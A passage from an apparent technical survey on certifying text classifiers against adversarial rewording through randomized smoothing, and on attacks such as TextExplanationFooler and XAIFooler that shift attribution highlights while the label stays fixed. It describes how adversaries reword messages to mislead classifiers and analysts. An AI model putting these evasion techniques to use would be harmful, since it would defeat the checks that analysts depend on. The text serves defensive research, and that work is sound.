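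This ranking holds only if the GBM figures cover all documents. The two papers share two authors, so the earlier one may also have attacked only correctly labelled documents without saying so. If it did, its 67.3% would fall to 49.0% and S-GBT would be ahead again. S-GBT is slightly behind ASCC and ATFL either way.

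## Proving a prediction safe with randomized smoothing

Unlike IBP, randomized smoothing doesn't use the network's internals, so it also works on models like BERT. It makes many randomly altered copies of a document, has the classifier label each copy, and returns the label with the most votes. The certificate is based on the maximum number of votes an attacker could change. The method works with any classifier that returns a label, even one the defender can reach only through a paid interface.

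### From votes to a certificate

The base classifier labels each copy, and the voting classifier returns the majority label. One way to alter the copies is to hide words at random, so the depot message might become "The ___ ___ the northern ___ before ___". RanMASK, the version of this method in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), handles each document in four steps.

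1. Make 1,000 altered copies, classify them all and take the label with the most votes.
2. Make 5,000 fresh copies and count the votes for that label.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit on the label's true share, meaning its share over all possible copies.
4. Find the largest number of changed words that would still leave the label a majority, starting from that limit. This number is the certified radius.

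The second batch has to be fresh because the label chosen from the first may have been the most common there by chance, so its share of that batch could be too high.

If $n_c$ of $n$ copies vote for the label, the lower limit $\underline p$ is the true share at which a count of $n_c$ or more would occur with probability only $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{j=n_c}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,\underline p^{\,j}(1-\underline p)^{n-j}=\alpha .$$

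With $\alpha=0.05$, 4,292 votes out of 5,000 give a lower limit of 0.85. A similar share of votes from a smaller sample, 86 out of 100, gives only about 0.79, so using more copies gives the same classifier a better certificate.

Sometimes the vote is too close to trust. If 520 copies are labeled "relevant" and 480 "irrelevant", a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The voting classifier can then abstain, meaning it returns no label. Some systems return the label anyway and set its certified radius to zero. Certified accuracy counts both outcomes as failures. In the analyst's case, a person should review any message on which the classifier abstains. If the software discarded these messages, the sender would only need to force a near tie, which is easier than changing the winning label.

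### How many votes the attacker can reach

Suppose a document has $L$ words, each copy keeps $k$ of them, and the attacker replaces $d$ words with anything. If a copy of the original and a copy of the altered document keep the same positions, and the attacker changed none of those positions, the two copies are identical and the base classifier gives them the same label. Their labels can differ only if the attacker changed at least one of the words they keep.

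There are $\binom{L}{k}$ ways to choose the kept words, and $\binom{L-d}{k}$ of them avoid every changed word. The share of copies that the attacker touches is therefore at most

$$\Delta = 1-\frac{\binom{L-d}{k}}{\binom{L}{k}} .$$

In the worst case, the attack changes the classifier's output on every touched copy from the correct label to a wrong one, so the label is safe if $\underline p-\Delta>0.5$.

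Here are the numbers for a 20-word document with two words kept and a lower limit of 0.85.

| Words changed | Copies touched | Share that remains | Certified? |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.750 | yes |
| 2 | 0.195 | 0.655 | yes |
| 3 | 0.284 | 0.566 | yes |
| 4 | 0.368 | 0.482 | no |

The certified radius is 3. There are only 190 ways to keep two words out of 20, so one could classify every copy and would not need the confidence limit. But a 43-word news item with four words kept has 123,410 possible copies, and a film review has far too many to list.

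Very short documents are hard to certify. The form for the depot message allows the sender to change two of its eight words. If each copy keeps one word, those changes affect a quarter of the copies, so the classifier must label at least seven of the eight single words "relevant". Two of the eight are "the", so at least one "the" must get that label on its own. If each copy keeps two words, the classifier must label all 28 pairs correctly. For this message, trying the 24 permitted wordings one by one is easier and more informative.

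### RanMASK's tighter radius

The worst case above is pessimistic, because some of the touched copies were probably voting for the wrong label already and the attacker gains nothing from them. Zeng and colleagues therefore multiply $\Delta$ by $\beta$, the share of touched copies that voted for the correct label before the attack. The condition becomes

$$\underline p-\beta\,\Delta>0.5 .$$

This is correct if $\beta$ is the value for the words the attacker changes. But the defender doesn't know which words those are, so Zeng and colleagues replace $\beta$ with the label's overall share of the vote. In the 20-word example, this gives $0.85-0.85\times0.368=0.537$ for four changed words, and the certified radius rises from 3 to 4.

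Using the overall share in the formula can overstate how many correct votes survive an attack. Suppose 12 of the 20 words point to the right label and 8 are filler, and the base classifier errs only when both kept words are filler. That happens in 28 of the 190 copies, so the correct label has 162 votes, or 85.3%. An attacker who replaces four of the 12 informative words affects 70 copies, all of which had voted correctly. If they all switch, 92 correct votes remain, or 48%, while the formula with the overall share gives a lower bound of 54%.

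Zeng and colleagues justify the shortcut with an experiment in which $\beta$ and the overall share were almost equal. But they chose the changed positions at random, while an attacker picks the positions that do the most damage, so RanMASK's published radii are better read as estimates for a typical choice of words than as proofs. Setting $\beta$ to 1 restores the proof but gives a smaller radius. *MaskPure* (2024), which also masks words, uses the same approximation, and *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to systems that rank documents.

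### Topic labels and labels that rest on one word

Hiding more words makes $\Delta$ smaller but leaves the base classifier fewer words to use. The table shows both effects for RanMASK with RoBERTa on 1,000 test documents from each collection. The radius is a median, so for at least half of the documents, the voting classifier's label is correct and has a radius at least that large.

| Words hidden | AG News, clean | AG News, radius | SST-2, clean | SST-2, radius |
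|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 50% | 95.7% | 1 | 89.3% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

When nine in ten words are hidden, the classifier can still sort news by topic but can no longer distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones. Many words in a news item point to its topic. If 20 of its 43 words do, and each copy keeps four words, 93% of the copies show at least one of the 20. A review may have only one word that reveals whether it is positive, and only 9% of the copies would show that word.

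Zeng and colleagues give the example of a text whose only positive word is "love". If the mask hides less than half of the words, most copies still contain "love" and the vote is correct. This is enough for clean accuracy but doesn't help the certificate. With 30% of the words hidden, "love" appears in 70% of the copies, and an attacker who replaces it changes all of those copies.

A better proof could not get around this, because a masking certificate covers every possible replacement, including "hate" for "love", which changes the correct label. A classifier with a certified radius of 1 on that text would have to label both versions positive. Topic labels seldom depend on one word, so a topic classifier can ignore any single word and still be right.

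### Sampling from synonyms

If the attacker may use only listed synonyms, the random alterations can be synonyms too. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces every word in each copy with a random draw from a noise set of up to 100 related words. The attacker may replace every word in the document, but only with words on the defender's list.

The proof compares noise sets. If "shipment" and "cargo" have noise sets that share 99 of 100 words, the random copies look nearly the same whichever of the two the sender wrote. Let $q_i$ be the smallest overlap between the noise set of word $i$ and that of any permitted substitute. Swapping words can then move a label's share by at most

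$$q = 1-\prod_i q_i ,$$

and the prediction is safe if the winner leads the runner-up by more than $2q$. With 20 replaceable words and overlaps of 99%, $q$ is 0.18, so with two labels the winner needs 68% of the votes. With overlaps of 95%, $q$ is 0.64 and no vote is large enough.

The noise sets must therefore overlap almost completely. Ye and colleagues build them from chains of synonyms, in which each word is a synonym of the next. If a chain connects 100 words or fewer, all of them get the same noise set, so swapping them can't affect the vote. This is close to giving connected words one shared symbol, which failed because long chains joined "good" to "bad". For larger groups, SAFER gives each word a noise set made of its own 100 nearest neighbours, which keeps "good" and "bad" apart but makes the overlaps imperfect.

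Accuracy depends heavily on the size of the noise sets. On IMDB with a convolutional network, sets of 20 words gave 88.5% clean accuracy and 65.6% certified accuracy. Sets of 100 gave 88.1% and 81.2%, and sets of 1,000 gave 67.5% and 65.1%. With BERT as the base classifier, SAFER's certified accuracy reached 87.35%, while IBP got 79.74% in the same test with its own small network. On Amazon reviews, SAFER reached only 24.92%, against 14.00% for IBP.

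The 87.35% depends heavily on the list of synonyms. In *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested SAFER on IMDB with Jia and colleagues' list, which they describe as more complicated than the one in the SAFER paper. Certified accuracy was 69.20%, barely above the 68.60% they measured for IBP. They also required 99.9% confidence in each certificate, which lowers the figure a little, but most of the 18-point drop probably comes from the list.

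### Noise after an encoder

Zhao and colleagues' method, CISS, combines smoothing with IBP. A shallow convolutional encoder first turns the document into a vector, and IBP gives an upper bound $\hat R$ on how far any permitted rewording can move that vector. CISS then makes many copies of the vector and adds Gaussian noise to each. BERT classifies the noisy copies, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

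For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, a standard result from work on images says that the majority label survives any shift of the vector up to

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The label is certified if $R\ge\hat R$. With $\sigma=1$ and a lower limit of 0.85, $R$ is 1.04, so the encoder must keep all rewordings within 1.04 of the original. Training adds a penalty whenever $\hat R$ comes too close to $R$, which pushes the encoder to place rewordings near each other.

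CISS uses 50 noisy copies to choose the label and 30,000 to certify it, because more copies make it possible to certify a larger distance. Even if all the copies agree, 1,000 can't certify a distance above 2.5 at 99.9% confidence, while 30,000 can reach 3.5.

On IMDB, CISS certified 76.45% of reviews against any number of word swaps from Jia and colleagues' list, 7 percentage points more than SAFER. An attack that searched the same list left 78.29% of reviews correctly classified, so few reviews that withstand these swaps went uncertified. On Yelp, CISS certified 90.58% of reviews. After Zhao and colleagues restructured the IMDB reviews with a paraphrasing attack, CISS still certified 74.4% of them against word swaps, though the certificate doesn't cover the restructuring itself.

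They give a causal explanation for these results. Professional critics may use more jargon and also write harsher reviews, so a classifier learns to treat jargon as a sign of a negative review, and an attacker can exploit that by adding jargon to a favourable one. They argue that noise stops the classifier from relying on such habits of style. This explanation is plausible, but the certificate holds whether or not it is correct.

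### Deleting words to cover insertions

Every certificate described so far assumes that the number of words stays the same, so inserting a single word voids it. *Text-CRS* (2023), an early attempt to cover more operations, certifies substitutions, insertions and deletions by treating them as reorderings of the words and bounded changes to their vectors. In *CERT-ED* (2024), Huang, Marchant and colleagues converted these guarantees into word edits and got a radius of zero for any text longer than two words. They were presenting a rival method, but the certified distances for transformers have the same problem.

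Their alternative goes back to *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023), by largely the same group at the University of Melbourne (not the Huang and colleagues who applied IBP to typos). RS-Del makes each copy by deleting each word independently with probability $p$. Deletion alone is enough to certify against insertions and substitutions as well.

Suppose the sender inserts $r$ words. With probability $p^r$ the random deletions remove all of them, and what is left is an ordinary random copy of the original. A label with share $\mu$ before the attack therefore keeps at least $p^r\mu$. With $p=0.9$ and $\mu=0.85$, five insertions leave at least 0.502. If the sender replaces $r$ words instead, a share $1-p^r$ of the copies still shows at least one of them, and the argument runs as it did for masking. For any mixture of edits and two labels, the certified radius is

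$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\ln(1.5-\mu)}{\ln p}\right\rfloor .$$

For the same values this gives 4. In practice the lower confidence limit takes the place of $\mu$.

RS-Del's main test was on malware, where attackers change bytes in a program to slip past a detector. It certified 91% of the test programs against any 128 byte edits with a few thousand runs of the model, whereas checking every variant would take more than $10^{308}$ runs. By construction, a valid certificate holds even against the attacker in the threat model, who knows both classifiers, the source of randomness and the certification method, and has unlimited computing power.

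CERT-ED extended the proof to more than two labels and applied it to text. With 90% of the words deleted, clean accuracy on SpamAssassin emails was 97.81%, compared with 98.02% for the unprotected RoBERTa, and the median certified radius was 6 words. On IMDB, clean accuracy fell from 93.47% to 88.26% and the median radius was 2. Results are usually worse for opinions than for topics. A radius of 2 still covers every text within two arbitrary edits of a film review, which is more than $10^{14}$ texts, though most are nonsense.

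A fixed deletion rate treats all documents alike. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, raise the rate for longer documents:

$$p(x)=\max\!\left(p_{\min},\;1-\frac{k}{|x|}\right),$$

where $|x|$ is the number of words. Beyond a certain length, every copy keeps about $k$ words on average. For IMDB with $k=23$, an 800-word review gets a deletion rate of 97.1% instead of 90%. If the correct label has 99% of the votes in either case, the certified radius for word swaps rises from 6 to 23. For insertions and deletions the proof is harder, because changing the length also changes the deletion rate, and the method checks every combination of edits up to the radius.

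The gains in the November 2025 tests were smaller than that example suggests, because most documents are shorter. A variant, AdaptDel+, uses search to choose the deletion rate for each range of lengths.

| Documents | Method | Clean | Average radius |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| IMDB | RanMASK | 86.87% | 2.33 |
| IMDB | CERT-ED | 88.26% | 2.35 |
| IMDB | AdaptDel | 87.99% | 2.86 |
| IMDB | AdaptDel+ | 88.06% | 2.77 |
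| SpamAssassin | RanMASK | 97.65% | 5.09 |
| SpamAssassin | CERT-ED | 97.81% | 5.03 |
| SpamAssassin | AdaptDel | 97.73% | 6.25 |
| SpamAssassin | AdaptDel+ | 96.93% | 12.35 |

(The AdaptDel paper's main table mislabels these two collections; its other tables label them correctly.) RanMASK's radii count only replaced words, so at the same radius the deletion methods give a stronger guarantee. For the spam filter, a radius of 12 lowers clean accuracy by about one point, which is a good trade-off. On Yelp reviews with five possible star ratings, every smoothed classifier lost more than 10 points of clean accuracy and none had an average radius above 1.

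Voting also helps against ordinary attacks that go beyond the certified radius. On 200 SpamAssassin emails, TextFooler cut a FreeLB-trained model's accuracy from 97% to 51%, but AdaptDel's only from 96% to 94%. However, TextFooler was not designed to defeat voting.

### Large language models

A prompted language model is well suited to randomized smoothing, which needs only the model's labels. But without special training, a model performs poorly on text with many missing words. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) fills in the missing words before asking the model for a label.

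The method first has a language model rank the words by importance and keeps a fixed number of them. It then makes copies of this shortened text, replacing words at random positions with synonyms, mostly from WordNet. It turns the copies into vectors, groups similar ones into clusters and discards everything outside the largest cluster. The language model labels the remaining copies, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

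With 1,000 copies per input and ChatGPT-3.5 as the base classifier, the average certified radius was 3.51 words on AG News and 1.58 on SST-2. RanMASK, run on the same shortened texts, got 2.78 and 1.24. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average radius was 1.16 words, compared with 0.80 for RanMASK. Clean accuracy was 84.3% on AG News and 91.0% on SST-2, but Wang and colleagues measured it with a different model, Vicuna. Preparing the copies was 6.8 times faster than in an earlier method because the synonyms came from a dictionary instead of a language model.

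These radii should not be treated as guarantees, for four reasons. The certificate uses RanMASK's approximation for $\beta$ under another name. It applies to the shortened text, and a sender who rewords the full message may change which words survive the shortening. The proof also assumes that two copies are identical whenever the attacker's words are hidden. That holds when hidden words are replaced with blanks, but a synonym of a hidden word still depends on the word the attacker chose. Finally, the formula for $\Delta$ requires the share of votes over all random copies, but the certificate uses the share within the largest cluster. The vote may well be hard to attack, though attack results can't prove it safe. On AG News, TextBugger succeeded 29.8% of the time against CluCERT and 47.1% against RanMASK.

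### Text that comes with an image

Messages often include pictures, and a harmless caption and a harmless photograph can be threatening together. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) certifies the joint decision when an attacker may change up to $d$ words and shift the image by a distance of up to $\epsilon$.

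Certifying the text and the image separately doesn't protect against an attacker who changes both. Suppose "unsafe" has 85% of the votes, and the attacker can flip 28 percentage points by changing the text or 28 by changing the image. Either change alone leaves a majority, but both together might leave only 29%. Delattre and colleagues add random noise to both inputs at once and compute the worst case over all combinations. They order the possible noisy inputs by how much more likely the attack makes them, then find the single cut-off at which an adversarially chosen classifier would do the most harm. With words alone, jumps in this ordering complicate the calculation, but the continuous image noise smooths them out.

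They also tried a method that samples words and pieces of the image independently, testing it on memes that are hateful only when the text and image are combined. It could not certify any of them because each copy showed the base classifier too little of the combination, much as heavy masking hides the word "love".

### What the guarantee leaves out

The table collects the main results for text. A dash marks a figure that the sources' main results do not state for that setting.

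| Method | Permitted changes | Documents | Clean | Certified | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| SAFER (CNN) | Any number of listed swaps | IMDB | 88.1% | 81.2% of reviews | — |
| CISS | Any number of swaps from a harder list | IMDB | — | 76.5% of reviews | 30,050 |
| RanMASK | Any replacement of a few words | AG News | 91.1% | At least half of items, 5 words (estimate) | 6,000 |
| AdaptDel | Insertions, deletions, replacements | SpamAssassin | 97.7% | 6.25 words on average | 5,000 |
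| CluCERT | Replacements in the shortened text | AG News | — | 3.51 words on average (estimate) | 1,000 |

The methods can't be ranked on this basis. SAFER and CISS cover swaps of every word in a review, but not the spelling "dep0t". AdaptDel covers "dep0t" and any other string, but only in a few places. None covers the full paraphrase of the depot message, which takes nine word edits.

Every certificate here applies only to the voting classifier. If the analyst's software runs the base classifier once per message to save time, the guarantee no longer holds. If it votes on the label but computes the highlights from a single run, the highlights have no guarantee. Smoothing can certify highlights too, but that requires a separate proof.

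The heavy computation is hard to avoid. On a modern data-centre graphics processor, AdaptDel took 2.9 seconds to certify one IMDB review and RanMASK took 13.3 seconds. For 10,000 such documents, that is 8 hours and 37 hours, whereas IBP with its small network would need about a minute. A defender who wants only the vote can make fewer copies, and could run the full procedure only on messages where the certificate would affect what the analyst does. With a commercial language model, the defender would also have to pay for the thousand calls per message.

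The confidence level applies to each document separately. At 95%, up to 50 of 1,000 lower limits may be too high, and CISS's 99.9% level reduces this to one. False certificates should be rarer, because a slightly high limit produces one only when it lifts a borderline document above the certification threshold.

The analyst also sees only the final version of a reworded message, not the original. A radius of 3 on an incoming message means that every text within three edits of it gets the same label, so if the sender made three edits or fewer, the original would have been labelled the same way. If the sender made ten, the voting classifier may label the resulting message "irrelevant" with a certified radius of 3.

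## Measuring how far highlights can be moved while the label stays the same

Everything certified so far concerns the label. The sender in the second column of the form has another aim: the message stays "relevant", but the highlights miss the words for the goods and the place. Let $A(x)$ be the permitted rewordings of a message $x$, $g(x)$ its attributions, and $d$ a distance between two sets of attributions. The attacker's problem is to find

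$$\tilde x^{*}=\arg\max_{\tilde x\in A(x)} d\big(g(\tilde x),g(x)\big)\quad\text{such that } \tilde x \text{ and } x \text{ get the same label.}$$

The depot message has only 24 permitted wordings, so its sender can compute the highlights for each one on a similar model and pick the best. Longer texts need a search. Attribution robustness is higher when the largest possible change in the attributions is smaller. Most researchers count any change in the attributions, wherever the highlights end up, so a large measured change doesn't by itself mean that this sender would succeed.

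### Why a certified label leaves the highlights exposed

A certificate for the label bounds the score. Attributions, however, depend on how the score responds to each word, and that response can change completely while the score hardly changes.

Suppose the network's score is the larger of two numbers, $a$ and $b$. The first depends mostly on the words for the goods and the place, and the second depends mostly on the words for direction and time. A ReLU network can compute this maximum because $\max(a,b)=a+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$. The values are invented.

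| Message ends in | $a$ | $b$ | Score | Words with a large gradient |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| "before dawn" | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.93 | shipment, depot |
| "before daybreak" | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | northern, daybreak |

If any score above 0.5 means "relevant", a proof can certify that label for both messages by a wide margin. But the gradient passes only through the larger number, so the saliency map switches from one pair of words to the other. Sarpong and Commey describe the general case, in which a ReLU network's output consists of linear pieces, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the border to the next.

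Training a classifier to keep its label under attack doesn't stop its highlights from being moved either. Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked Integrated Gradients on three classifiers, including a BERT trained on TextFooler's output, in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*. The table gives the average rank correlation between the old and new attributions for one-sentence film reviews with at most 10% of their words changed. In the last column, the new text was chosen at random from the permitted ones.

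| Classifier | Rewording chosen to move attributions | Random choice |
|---|---:|---:|
| DistilBERT | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| BERT, adversarially trained | 0.53 | 0.73 |

The table has no row for an ordinary BERT, so the adversarial training may have helped, hurt or had no effect, but it didn't make the highlights stable. A random choice also produces more than half of the drop, so these attributions are fragile even when nobody searches for the worst case.

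### Searching for words that move the attributions

TextExplanationFooler, by Ivankay and colleagues, is the search that produced the Romanian air base example. It blanks out each word in turn and records how far the attributions move. It then works through the words, starting with the one that had the largest effect. For each word, it tries up to 15 neighbours with the same part of speech and keeps the one that moves the attributions most without changing the label. The attacker needs the classifier's scores and the attributions, but no gradients.

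They tested the attack on five datasets and six kinds of classifier, with saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and attention weights. In every combination, it lowered the correlation more than random synonyms did. Attacking the words in random order weakened the attack only slightly, but choosing the synonyms at random weakened it a lot. No classifier was clearly more robust than the others for the two gradient methods. Attention weights in transformers seemed somewhat steadier than the other attributions, though less so in BERT's later layers.

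The sender of the depot message can't query the analyst's system, so the results for transferred attacks matter more here. Rewordings built against one classifier and highlighting method also changed the attributions of others. With a tenth of the words changed, the correlation was in some cases about 0.4 lower than with random swaps, but transferred attacks were much weaker than direct ones. Even a fixed list of common swaps, applied without any queries, had an effect, though it includes swaps a reader would notice, such as "movie" to "cinematographic" and "said" to "avowed". The sentence-similarity score mostly stayed above 0.7, a level that even random word swaps can reach.

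*Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues, 2022) compared four kinds of edit on 872 one-sentence film reviews, using RoBERTa and Integrated Gradients. An attack succeeded if the label stayed the same and the cosine similarity between the old and new attributions fell below a threshold.

| Edit | Average words changed | Success |
|---|---:|---:|
| Misspelling | 1.8 | 86.0% |
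| Synonym | 1.6 | 67.1% |
| Different word ending | 2.0 | 39.5% |
| Deletion | 3.0 | 32.1% |

The misspelling attack targeted the word with the highest attribution, for example by changing "astounding" to "astoumding", while the deletion attack removed the words with the lowest. If the classifier no longer recognises its most important word, the attributions must shift to other words. These rates therefore don't show that misspelling is inherently the most harmful edit.

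### Change in attributions divided by change in text

TextExplanationFooler's score ignores how much the text changed, so an attack that ruins a sentence can look as good as one that nobody would notice. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, therefore divide one change by the other:

$$k(x)=\max_{\tilde x}\frac{d\big(g(\tilde x),g(x)\big)}{d_{\text{text}}(\tilde x,x)} .$$

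The score is the largest ratio of change in attributions to change in text, taken over nearby texts with the same label. It is a local version of the Lipschitz constant that LipsLev uses for labels, and a high value means the highlights are fragile. The numerator is $(1-r)/2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of attributions. The main denominator is $d_{\text{text}}=1-s$, where $s$ is the similarity of the two sentences' vectors on a scale from 0 to 1. Other measures tested for the denominator include the loss of fluency according to a language model.

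One example in the paper is "press the delete key". TextExplanationFooler changed it to "newspaper the delete key", with $r=0.60$ and $s=0.80$, so the ratio is $0.20/0.20=1$. The paper's new attack, TransformerExplanationAttack, produced "hit the delete key", with $r=-0.05$ and $s=0.98$, so the ratio is $0.525/0.02\approx26$. The paper reports 1.1 and 30, presumably from unrounded figures. The second rewording is plainly more worrying, and the gap between the two is much larger in the ratio than in $r$ or $s$ alone.

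The new attack hides words and has a language model fill the gaps, so its substitutes fit the context. In most combinations of classifier and highlighting method, it raised the estimate of $k$, summed over different shares of changed words, by 30% to 50% when the denominator used sentence vectors and by 50% to 150% when it used fluency. However, a word can fit the gap and be unrelated to the original word, and Atmakuri and colleagues dropped this source of substitutes for that reason after trying it. One of the new attack's successes changes a headline about Pittsburgh's quarterback from "ben vs. the streak" to "ben vs. the steelers", which is his own team. The similarity between the sentence vectors is still 0.97, and the ratio is 14.9.

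The ratio is also very sensitive when the denominator is small; for example, $k$ doubles if $s$ rises from 0.98 to 0.99. The ratio is useful for comparing two highlighting methods on the same texts with the same text distance, but a value of 15 has no meaning by itself.

### Separating the attack from LIME's own noise

LIME deletes words at random, so two runs on the same unaltered message can give different highlights. A researcher who runs LIME once before the attack and once after it will count this noise as part of the attack's effect.

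In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) first measured how much LIME's explanations vary when the text is unchanged. They explained each text using between 1,000 and 7,000 random copies and compared the results with those from LIME's default of 5,000. The average similarity was 82.0% for short texts from a gender-bias collection, 84.0% for patients' descriptions of symptoms and 71.5% for IMDB reviews. Part of the difference comes from varying the number of copies, so repeated runs at 5,000 would measure the noise more cleanly. Explanations were clearly least stable with few copies. Sinha and colleagues had used only 500, so their LIME results probably overstate what an attacker can do.

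The attack, XAIFooler, leaves the top few words unchanged and swaps less important ones, keeping each swap that makes the list of highlights less similar to the original. It can change at most 10% of the words according to the main text, or 20% according to the appendix. The table shows the share of top words that were still at the top after the attack, with BERT as the classifier.

| Texts | Top words counted | LIME noise only | Random swaps | XAIFooler |
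|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IMDB reviews | 5 | 83% | 80% | 72% |
| Symptoms | 3 | 85% | 80% | 74% |
| Gender bias | 2 | 87% | 75% | 71% |

On IMDB, noise alone pushes an average of 0.85 words out of the top five, and the attack pushes out 1.4. The attack therefore accounts for about half a word, and a test without the noise baseline would have measured an effect about two and a half times as large. The search is also biased because it compares many noisy explanations and keeps the most extreme, so some of its apparent gains may be due to chance. Rerunning LIME on the final text would remove those chance gains, for the same reason that randomized smoothing needs a fresh batch of copies.

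In some texts, the word rankings change much more than average. In one description of symptoms, changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved the word "joint" in "joint pain" from third place to eleventh. In another text, which already contained "thinking", the attack changed "think" to "thinking", and "thinking" rose from fifth place to first. LIME treats all copies of a word as one feature and deletes them together, so a second copy can give the word more influence.

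These attacks are slow because each candidate rewording needs its own explanation, and each explanation takes thousands of runs of the classifier. With RoBERTa, XAIFooler took more than nine minutes per IMDB review. A sender with unlimited use of a similar model can still carry out such an attack.

### Measures that disagree about the same highlights

All these results depend on how one compares two lists of highlights. Suppose the depot message's content words have these ranks before and after the swap:

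| Rank | Original | Reworded |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | shipment | northern |
| 2 | depot | daybreak |
| 3 | northern | shipment |
| 4 | dawn | depot |
| 5 | reaches | reaches |

Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the first $k$ words that both lists have in common. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared words by the number of different words in the two lists together. Spearman's rank correlation pairs each word with its replacement and compares their ranks. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) averages the overlap at every depth, with more weight on the top of the list:

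$$\mathrm{RBO}=\frac{1-p}{1-p^{n}}\sum_{m=1}^{n}p^{\,m-1}\,\frac{|A_{1:m}\cap B_{1:m}|}{m} .$$

Here $A_{1:m}$ and $B_{1:m}$ are the first $m$ words of each list, and $n$ is the length of the lists. A smaller $p$ puts more weight on the first few words. In the last column, "daybreak" counts as nine tenths of a match for "dawn".

| Measure (1 = unchanged) | Exact words | With synonyms |
|---|---:|---:|
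| Top-2 overlap | 0 | 0 |
| Top-4 overlap | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Jaccard index | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| RBO, $p=0.5$ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| RBO, $p=0.9$ | 0.39 | 0.46 |

If a score below 0.5 counts as a successful attack, this one succeeds on four measures and fails on two. The analyst's software highlights two words, so top-2 overlap is the measure that matches what the analyst sees, and the attack succeeds completely on it.

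The choice of measure has just as large an effect on published success rates. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, attacked LIME explanations of DistilBERT and stopped each attack once the similarity fell below a set threshold. They then rescored the successful attacks with synonyms counted as partial matches. For the Jaccard index, the rescored version is

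$$J_W=\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{Syn}(a_i,b_i)}{|A\cup B|},$$

where $b_i$ is the word paired with $a_i$, and $\mathrm{Syn}$ is 1 for identical words and lower for others. These are the success rates on symptom descriptions with a threshold of 50%.

| Measure guiding the attack | Exact words | Rescored with synonyms |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Kendall" | 100% | 96% |
| Jaccard index | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 92% | 0% |
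| RBO, $p=0.5$ | 24% | 24% |
| RBO, $p=0.7$ | 20% | 12% |
| RBO, $p=0.9$ | 8% | 0% |

Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word has moved. The measure they call Kendall's tau actually counts the positions at which the lists differ, so one new word at the top can shift all the others and bring the similarity to zero. They consider this measure useless here because LIME's own noise is enough to cause a drop. They also find the Jaccard index and the footrule too sensitive at the looser thresholds, and prefer RBO.

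The experiment doesn't show that LIME is as safe as the fall from 98% to 8% suggests. The search stopped as soon as it crossed the threshold, so most successes were only just below it. In a similar experiment in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (Burger and Walter, 2025), successful Jaccard attacks with a 50% threshold ended at an average similarity of 0.47. Adding a little credit for synonyms raises the similarity of such a text back above the threshold, so the attack no longer counts as a success. A fair test would let the attacker search against the weighted measure from the start.

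The synonym scores came from ordinary word vectors, which tend to place opposites close together. *Quantifying True Robustness* (Burger, 2025) repeats the rescoring with another set of vectors and with a WordNet synonym list, and reports that the main findings held. One of its examples shows why some weighting is reasonable. In a patient's highlights, "worried" was third before the attack and "alarmed" was third after it. A measure based on exact words counts this as a loss, but a doctor would learn the same thing from either word.

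RBO has a weakness too. Burger and Walter looked for the fewest word substitutions needed to lower it, and found that changing "really sick" to "truly sick" lowered RBO with $p=0.5$ to 0.491. But this measure falls to about 0.5 if the two top words merely trade places, and when their attributions are nearly equal, LIME's noise could cause that without any attack.

### When the highlights ought to change

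A good objection to all these experiments is that accurate highlights should change if a rewording changes how the classifier arrives at its score. In one of Sinha and colleagues' examples, "a sometimes tedious film" became "a occasionally exasperating flick". The label stayed negative, but the classifier's confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.57, so it would be strange if the attributions had stayed the same. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about its own attribution method, whose rankings may change under paraphrase when the dependencies between words change.

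XAIFooler's rule against swapping the top words is one response, since replacing a highlighted word changes the list almost by definition. Synonym weighting is another. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, propose comparing attributions only between inputs that the classifier itself treats alike. If $F_y$ is the raw score of the predicted label, two inputs count as similar when

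$$|F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta\quad\text{and}\quad\lVert x-\tilde x\rVert_2\le\rho .$$

They then average the change in attributions over such inputs to judge the highlighting method separately from the classifier's own fragility. They tested the idea only on images.

This condition would exclude the review whose confidence fell to 0.57. It would probably keep the two depot messages, which scored 0.93 and 0.91, even though the network in that example switched from $a$ to $b$. Nearly equal scores don't guarantee that the classifier used the same evidence.

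In that example the saliency map is correct both times, because it shows which words would change the score if their vectors moved slightly. But the analyst needs to know which words support the label. Deleting "northern" and "daybreak" from the reworded message might bring $b$ close to zero, but if $a$ stayed at 0.90, the score would fall only from 0.91 to 0.90. The message would still be "relevant" because of "shipment" and "depot", which the software no longer highlights.

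## Making highlights harder to move

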